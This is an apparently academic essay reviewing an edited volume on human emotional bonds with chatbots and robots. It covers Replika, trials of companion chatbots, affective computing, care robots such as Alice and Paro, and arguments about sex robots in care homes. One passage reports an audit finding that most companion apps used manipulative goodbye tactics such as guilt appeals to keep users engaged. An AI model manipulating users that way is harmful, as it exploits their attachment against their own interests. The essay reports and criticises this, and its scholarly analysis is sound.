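Her account of Replika's abilities is out of date. In 2018 its makers said about 30 per cent of its sentences were scripted, and when she wrote, the app often misunderstood users in complex conversations. She says its advice was either programmed in advance or reflected what the user had already told it. Chatbots now follow long, complicated conversations and offer advice that goes well beyond what the user has said. But her argument depends on Replika's lack of feelings and moral responsibility, which she never infers from its poor conversation. She writes that other limits would remain "even if these failures could be technically overcome". A fluent chatbot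 still has no life of its own to draw on, and talking to it still takes little patience. Fluency probably increases the benefits she lists. It also makes it harder for users to stay fully aware of the limits, because clumsy replies used to remind them that they were talking to a machine.

### Evidence from controlled trials

Whether Replika leaves people better off is partly an empirical question, and there is now better evidence than users' own reports. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika was not especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of the Replika users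 who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game players.

In the trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with others, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. Yet they did not score differently on a separate scale of social health. This bears directly on Weber-Guskar's evidence, because users' reports that a chatbot has helped them may partly reflect how they see the chatbot. But the trial was small and could have missed modest effects in either direction.

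In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 3,534 participants in Britain. They altered the internal activations of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 participants had a single conversation.

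The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Effect of the warmer versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
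| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who talk to a warm version about emotional matters instead of a cold one about politics.

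These findings count against Weber-Guskar's optimism without showing that warm chatbots harm people on average. People grew more attached, but without the lasting benefits that would make the attachment good. Conversations improved their mood for a while, though this effect faded too. The trials are an imperfect test of Weber-Guskar's case, because the researchers assigned people to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, whereas Libby used hers while she was shut in alone.

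Evidence on heavier use is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. On average, they became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Those who talked for longer were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but this may be because lonely people talk for longer. Guingrich and Graziano point out that all the effects were very small, with coefficients of at most 0.06, and that the trial had no control group of people who didn't use a chatbot.

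The British trial also tests the claim that attachment depends on deception. Most participants still believed at the end that AI is not truly conscious, yet sadness at parting rose over the month for every version. It is therefore unlikely that people become attached only because they mistake AI for conscious. But a month with a warm version made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. If Weber-Guskar is right that these systems feel nothing, using them gradually weakens users' awareness of this, which she requires. So explaining the limits once, when someone installs the app, may not be enough.

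The companies' conduct is a more serious problem for her. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye, including appeals to guilt, suggestions that the user would miss something and metaphors of physically holding the user back. These tactics kept people more engaged. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues on Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. It also cites a group of users whom Liu and colleagues call "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely but score higher on problematic use.

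None of this shows that every attachment to a chatbot is bad. Weber-Guskar's optimism depends on appropriate design, and a company could build a companion that lets people leave. But five apps out of six is a poor record, and understanding that the chatbot has no feelings does little to help users.

### Quarrelling with machines

A companion that never objects to anything is the opposite extreme from an app that makes its users feel guilty. Jacqueline Bellon and Tom Poljanšek fear that such a companion could make people dissatisfied with human company. Loh and Loh introduce Bellon and Poljanšek's chapter as being about whether robots should simulate negative emotions, but most of it is about whether people should express frustration at machines.

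Bellon and Poljanšek start from a distinction drawn by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. If a stone turns out to be heavier than I expected, I correct my expectation. If a friend breaks a promise, I still believe he should have kept it. Telling him I am angry may change what he does next time, and it shows him that I have needs of my own. It can also teach others what I value, and it may be a relief. Shouting at a chair after stubbing a toe on it may bring relief too, but it will not affect the chair.

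Unlike chairs, machines that detect emotions can respond to them. Some could only acknowledge the user's frustration, which would be little help from a ticket machine to someone whose train is leaving. Others could switch to a different prepared behaviour. A more advanced system, which did not exist when the chapter appeared, would work out what the user had expected and adapt by itself. The better it adapted, the more its user might come to expect the same from people, as though they had no wishes of their own.

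Designers could counteract this by building machines that sometimes refuse a request or ask users to justify themselves. Bellon and Poljanšek see the appeal but worry that such a machine would only simulate autonomy. People might trust it too much, or blame it for faults that are the manufacturer's responsibility. Simulated needs are also a risk. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, people who depend emotionally on Replika often think it has needs they must attend to, which can damage their mental health.

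Designers can at least partly avoid the apparent dilemma between a compliant machine that spoils its users and a defiant one that deceives them, because a machine can refuse without pretending to be hurt. For example, a chatbot could decline to write a cruel message and explain that its makers have ruled this out. Users would then meet some resistance and know who is responsible for it. The chatbot still could not give them experience of another person's freedom, which Bellon and Poljanšek think people need in order to learn what trust and promises mean. In their view, nobody can fully trust a machine, because it cannot choose to act differently than expected.

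### Affective computing and justice

Affective computing is technology that simulates emotions and detects them from people's faces, posture, gestures and speech, and sometimes from skin temperature and conductivity. Brand, Bossert and Potthast argue that ethical debate about it has focused too much on the individual user. They judge the technology by the principle of sustainable development in the United Nations' Brundtland Report of 1987. Under that principle, societies should meet present needs, especially the essential needs of the world's poor, without preventing future generations from meeting their own.

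From this perspective, it matters whom the systems work for. Developers have trained many AI systems mainly on data from white people, and affective computing usually relies on a scale of six basic emotions, which is too crude for complicated social situations. Errors can have serious consequences when the authorities use such software to mark people as suspicious or potentially aggressive. The systems also work properly only if people do not hide their feelings. The three authors therefore want the law to protect data about emotions as strictly as medical data.

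Brand, Bossert and Potthast also describe a form of deception that requires no false statement. A teaching robot that responds kindly when a child struggles with a maths problem may lead the child to expect comfort from it when a pet dies. The child generalises from one caring response, as people reasonably do with one another. They recommend that developers make the limits of their systems clear and involve future users in the design.

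Justice also affects which systems are worth building. The chapter favours using affective computing to make good education available in poor countries over using it to help companies gauge the mood of potential customers. It expresses doubt that the benefits will justify the enormous cost of development, and suggests that schools flexible enough to attend to pupils' emotional needs in person may be a better investment than robots that simulate emotion.

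Brand, Bossert and Potthast ask who benefits, a question that the debate about Replika mostly ignores. Their approach is less useful for deciding whether a particular attachment is good. A cheap companion could reach millions of people who cannot afford a therapist or a carer, and so appear to satisfy the priority for the poor, while richer people kept human company. Brand, Bossert and Potthast could object that a just society must meet emotional needs, including the needs to be cared for and respected. That objection works only if a machine cannot meet those needs, as Imke von Maur argues in her chapter on care.

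## Robots for care, love and sex

Imke von Maur, a philosopher at Osnabrück, opens her chapter in Loh and Loh with a talking robot called Alice. It has a soft female face on a plastic toy's body and cannot walk. In Sander Burger's documentary *Alice Cares* (2015), researchers in Amsterdam introduce Alice to three elderly women to make them less lonely. One of them, Ms Remkes, at first tells Alice that she prefers a living human being. Later she goes to a café with a researcher, who carries Alice, and proudly tells the waitress about the project. Burger invites viewers to conclude that she has found a companion, but von Maur suspects that she was enjoying the attention of the researchers and the film crew. People often feel and behave differently when they know they are being studied, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect.

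The problem that Alice's designers want to solve is real. Loneliness affects over a quarter of older adults worldwide, according to Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*. Von Maur's argument against solving it with robots runs as follows:

1. Caring *for* someone means doing things for them, while caring *about* someone means minding what happens to them as a unique individual.
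2. People are lonely because nobody cares about them.
3. Robots can do things for people, but they cannot mind what happens to anyone.
4. So robots cannot relieve loneliness.
5. If a society treats simulated care as care, its members may stop expecting the real thing.

Caring about someone in this sense requires neither love nor sacrifice. A nurse can keep a professional distance as long as it matters to her whether the patient is happy or sad. She answers in her own voice, so she may disagree or get annoyed. The patient can often care back by taking an interest in how the nurse is doing. Von Maur does not require this, because people can truly care about someone with severe dementia.

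Von Maur illustrates how robots respond to emotion with a scenario that De Carolis and colleagues wrote for their robot NICA. Nicola, who is 73 and misses his grandchildren, mutters "poor me" on his bench. Software classifies his tone of voice as negative and low in arousal, and calculates a probability of 0.74 that he is in a bad state. Because the robot's goal is to keep him well, it selects and carries out a plan labelled "console". Von Maur argues that none of this means anything to the robot, which would produce "I hate you" as readily as "I love you" if the input required it.

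She concludes that robots "in principle" cannot care, which is more than her argument supports. She assumes that robots have no feelings, though she concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, nobody knows. She can say only that there is no good reason to think a robot like NICA cares about Nicola, but this is enough for her case against Alice.

Von Maur's fear about expectations is harder to assess, because she presents it only as a possibility and cites no study of people who have lived with a robot like Alice. Shannon Vallor worried that carers would lose their skills, whereas von Maur worries about what the people they look after will come to accept. She compares this with what happened to the word "friend" on Facebook, although most people still know the difference between a Facebook friend and a real one. She thinks the danger is greater for care, because researchers, companies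 and politicians promote robots like Alice as "the care of tomorrow". She does not want a ban, and she welcomes robots that lift patients or remind staff about medicines, since they may give carers more time to care.

### When human carers do not care

Participants at the workshop asked whether human carers do not also treat people as objects. Von Maur replies in her chapter that the indifference of some humans does not justify using machines that cannot care at all. That is true, but the objection still weakens her case. When a robot takes over the tasks of an indifferent carer, the resident does not lose someone who cares about her. How much harm a robot does therefore depends on whom it replaces.

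Unlike a robot, an indifferent carer may still come to care, and others can sensibly reproach him if he doesn't. Von Maur herself says that even the word "indifferent" does not fit machines. But then a robot cannot treat anyone as an object either. People do that when they leave a lonely resident with a machine and call it care. Managers do much the same when they employ too few nurses for anyone to sit down and talk. The workshop's question leaves von Maur's account of care intact, but it makes robots only one example of what she objects to.

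She also rejects the defence that a robot is better than nothing, because societies could instead spend the money on human care and pay carers properly. This is sound advice for a government, but it is less help to someone who is alone now.

### Lancaster's case for sex robots in care homes

Karen Lancaster, a philosopher at Nottingham, argues that care homes should provide sex robots for their residents. She quotes a nurse who does not know how to help a frustrated resident whose disability prevents him from masturbating. In a study by Gott and Hinchcliff, over 60 per cent of respondents over 70 rated sex as at least moderately important, though many people assume that the old have no such desires. Those who rated it lower often explained that they never expected to have sex again. Care homes also make sex difficult. Some have no lockable bedrooms and only single beds, and some forbid residents,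 even married couples, to sleep in each other's rooms.

Lancaster first goes through the alternatives.

| Option | Advantages | Lancaster's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Other residents | Love and companionship as well as sex; the ideal for those who can manage it | About three women for every man in British homes, and over four among those aged 85 and over; many residents are too frail |
| Nurses | They already give intimate physical care | Nurses would lose control over their own bodies, many would resign, and abusers could claim consent |
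| Sex workers | Experienced, and able to work around disabilities | Possible coercion and trafficking, legal risks for the home, stigma |
| Sexual aids | Cheap and discreet; each resident can have their own | Some residents cannot use them, and others want more than masturbation |

She rules out only the nurses. In her workshop talk, according to Ellerich-Groppe, she concluded that sex robots could contribute more than the alternatives to a good life for many residents. In the chapter she is more cautious and calls them one plausible option, not necessarily the best for everybody.

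Her main argument relies on Martha Nussbaum's view that a decent society gives people certain opportunities, whether or not they use them. Nussbaum's list includes "opportunities for sexual satisfaction". People who live independently can look for a partner or buy a robot. A care home takes away much of this freedom, so Lancaster thinks it owes residents something in return. She thinks this holds even though many people outside have no sex, just as a home may not serve bad food even though many people who live alone eat badly. She also rejects the objection that people can survive without sex, since they can survive without friends too.

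Lancaster found hardly any research on whether residents would want a robot, but she points out that a home may offer yoga even if only a few residents attend. She adds that residents have a right to some sexual outlet but not specifically to a robot, just as they have a right to some physical activity but not specifically to yoga. This comparison limits her conclusion more than she acknowledges. A home could do a good deal to support that right by providing locks and double beds and having staff knock, so it would owe a robot, at most, to residents for whom nothing else works.

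Kathleen Richardson, a leading critic of sex robots, argues that they encourage men to see women as sex objects. Lancaster answers that most care home residents are heterosexual women, who would choose a robot that looks male. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, and the resident in her opening example is a man.

Another premise is that sex robots, unlike swimming pools, are easy to provide. Lancaster puts the price of a typical one at £2,000 to £4,000. She later concedes that today's models are unsuitable. Female ones weigh about 30 to 60 kilograms, cannot support their own weight and lie still during sex. They could crush a frail person underneath, and a frail person on top would have to do all the moving. She asks for lighter, gentler and more active robots with a panic button, and says her argument applies once they exist. But the price of today's models is weak evidence of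 what a robot that can move safely on top of a frail person would cost.

Lancaster does not worry about the robot's consent as long as it is not sentient. She considers only residents with full mental capacity and says that others would need further safeguards and more philosophical work. That leaves out many people in care homes, but she has good reason to stop there. A resident has to understand that the partner is a machine, want sex with it now, and remember how to call for help. If a resident's dementia varied from day to day, the staff would have to judge each time whether that person met these conditions.

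She gives too little attention to the nurses' consent. She treats cleaning and maintaining the robots as an inconvenience that residents' quality of life outweighs. A very frail resident might also need a nurse's help to get into position, and the nurse could reasonably refuse.

### A lonely resident and a robot seal

Von Maur and Lancaster write about very different machines, but both arguments can apply to Paro, a robot seal designed to calm people in long-term care. Suppose a care home offers Paro to an 85-year-old widow who has full mental capacity and whose visitors have stopped coming.

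Lancaster mentions Paro when she discusses the objection that a relationship with a sex robot is one-sided. She cites studies from 2004 and 2006 in which Paro reduced old people's stress and increased their communication. She reasons that if a one-sided bond with a robot seal can be good for people, so can one with a sex robot. The same reasoning supports giving the widow a Paro. The home is responsible for her emotional welfare as well as her physical care. A one-sided bond may improve her emotional welfare, and a robot seal is easy to provide. Withholding the seal in case she grows too fond of it would be paternalistic.

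In two footnotes, von Maur exempts the robot seal Paro from her criticism, provided nobody claims that it cares. But in her view the widow is lonely because nobody cares about her, and Paro cannot change that. The home may therefore give her the seal to enjoy, but it may not record that it has dealt with her loneliness.

Lancaster's reasoning depends on the premise that a one-sided bond can meet a person's need for company if it makes her feel better. Von Maur rejects this premise because she thinks lonely people need someone who cares about them, and a pleasant feeling is no substitute. Both would prefer human company for the widow, so the disagreement has no practical effect until the home treats the seal as a reason to stop looking for a visitor.

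On this premise von Maur is more convincing. If the widow learned that a friendly weekly visitor had always found her boring and came only for the fee, she would feel that she had been lonelier than she knew. However, this is no reason to withhold Paro, since she can enjoy the seal's company without taking it for a friend. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) compares bonds with robots to those between people and their pets, as Weber-Guskar does, and adds that a robot shaped like an animal probably raises fewer expectations than a humanoid one.

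Neither author would have an answer if she had dementia, because Lancaster sets such residents aside and von Maur explicitly leaves open whether robot pets are justifiable as a treatment for it. This is a serious gap, since much of the research on Paro concerns people with dementia.

### What trials of companion robots have found

Von Maur predicts that people will stay lonely with a robot in their home, and may realise even more clearly that nobody cares about them. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports contrary evidence from a controlled study of 60 older people living alone, with 30 in a group with an AI care robot and 30 in a control group. Over two months, loneliness, social isolation and depression improved significantly in the robot group compared with the control group. In interviews, participants credited the robot's companionship and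 the return of a daily routine.

Other results in the same review are weaker. Fifteen single older people became less lonely after repeated meetings with Lovot, another companion robot, but the study had no control group. Some users of the robot Hyodol reported less loneliness and depression, though the changes were not statistically significant.

The evidence on robots for people with dementia is mixed. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* covers seven studies of robots and quality of life. Two randomised trials, one of them with Paro, found a significant improvement. In another randomised trial, quality of life fell significantly in the Paro group. Dementia gets worse with time, so the fall does not prove that Paro did harm, but it makes Lancaster's premise about the benefits of one-sided bonds less secure than the two early studies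 she cites suggest.

The 60-person study supports her premise, at least for people living at home. It weakens von Maur's premise less than it seems to. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* defines loneliness as arising from a gap between the social connections people have and those they want. A robot could narrow this gap by giving people company, or by making them want less of it. Von Maur fears the latter, and a loneliness score alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would also have to ask participants what they still expect from other people, and count their visitors.

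Von Maur also claims that there are better alternatives. Researchers can test this only by comparing robots with other things a home could offer. The first randomised trial of Paro, by Moyle and colleagues in Australia, did compare it with another activity, according to *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. But *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* brings together sixteen systematic reviews of social robots for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, published between 2017 and 2025, and all of them compared the robots with usual care. Such comparisons can show that a home does better with a robot than without one, but not that a robot does better than an extra hour with a person.

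In practice, robots and human company often come together. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* describes sessions with Paro and Lovot in Canadian care homes that lasted 5 to 30 minutes, with relatives, students or staff helping. When residents brighten up in such a session, the people in the room may be part of the reason, as von Maur suspected of Ms Remkes's trip to the café.

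### Three questions about sex and love robots

Cindy Friedman, Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank write about people who want a robot as a partner. In the documentary *Hi, AI* (2019), a Texan called Chuck has morning coffee with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot, and tells it about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child. The three philosophers focus on humanoid robots because people respond more emotionally to a human shape and take offence at it more easily. They ask three questions and set out the answers in the literature without choosing between them.

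Toni Loh, one of the book's editors, thinks intimate emotions keep their value even if their object looks human but feels nothing. Loh regards responding emotionally to robots as an ability and a part of human diversity, and extends this view to a woman who fell in love with the Berlin Wall. Robert Sparrow disagrees, and denies that kindness to a robot can be a virtue. Someone who treated a child sex robot lovingly would hardly be displaying a valuable ability. Catrin Misselhorn argues that emotions call for recognition from another mind. In her view, Chuck treats himself as a thing when he confides in a machine that cannot understand him. Others argue more modestly that time and feeling spent on a robot are not available for people.

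Misselhorn's charge seems too harsh. People who talk at gravesides or write in diaries what they cannot yet tell anyone do not turn themselves into things. Neil McArthur suggests that victims of sexual abuse might use a robot to become comfortable with intimacy again before they try it with a person. The worry about wasted feeling is more plausible, but it depends on whether someone like Chuck would otherwise have found a human partner. In the end, he decided the relationship was not for him.

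**Does it disrespect people to give a humanlike form and behaviour to a machine made for one-sided sexual satisfaction?** David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* did much to start this debate, considers mainly what users want. A possible defence of his approach is that technology exists to serve human purposes. Richardson replies that such robots are designed as if a partner's mind were unimportant, and that they encourage men to treat women in the same way. Sparrow adds that a robot cannot consent, so sex with it can only represent rape.

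Sparrow's inference is doubtful because a thing can represent an ability it lacks, as a doll at a tea party can stand for a willing guest. Richardson's generalisation does not fit every user. A man known as Davecat, who has lived with a doll for over twenty years, says of another of his dolls that he refuses to treat her "like a thing". But his attitude does not settle what the products express, since a company can sell a demeaning image of women to a considerate customer.

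Janna van Grunsven and Aimee van Wynsberghe point out that robots lack the vulnerable, bounded bodies of living beings and have a much narrower range of expression. These limits may make robots useful in some kinds of therapy, for example with autistic people.

**If a robot simulates emotional behaviour, does this affect how people ought to treat it?** It does not if robots are merely tools, because then the display of emotion only helps them do their job. Gunkel's relational approach can support either answer, depending on whether the owner relates to the robot as a tool or as a companion. John Danaher answers yes. He argues that we can rely only on people's behaviour in deciding how to treat them, so a robot that behaved the same way would deserve the same treatment. Kate Darling and others also answer yes, but their reason is that mistreating such robots might make people crueller.

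### What counts as an emotion

After the workshop, Ellerich-Groppe observed that how people judge these bonds depends heavily on how they talk about emotions. Rereading the answers shows this.

If an emotion is a feeling that someone has, Chuck's affection is real whatever Harmony is like, and Loh can value it for its own sake. Misselhorn thinks an emotion is also an appeal for a response, which fails when nobody is there to respond. Weber-Guskar's defence of one-sided relationships supports Loh, whereas Ruddick's ideal of mutual desire is closer to Misselhorn's view.

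How to treat the robot depends on whether emotions have to be felt or only shown. On the first view, a robot that cries without feeling anything has no claim to comfort. Danaher says that behaviour is all the evidence anyone has of emotions, which doesn't commit him to saying that emotions are nothing more than behaviour. In a footnote about other minds, von Maur holds that we have good reasons to believe that people are conscious and animals can suffer, but that we lack such reasons for machines. This can serve as a reply to Danaher. One such reason is that other people have bodies and brains like our own. If this counts as evidence, we could have more reason to be concerned for one being than for another that behaves identically.

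Disrespect depends least on the definition. A robot that feels nothing can still present women as partners whose feelings do not matter, because it only has to represent a woman to do so. Friedman, Nyholm and Frank make a similar point about how people treat robots when they distinguish *having* a morally relevant property from *imitating* or *symbolising* it. They think imitation or symbolism might be enough to make some ways of treating a robot wrong, even if it has no emotions.
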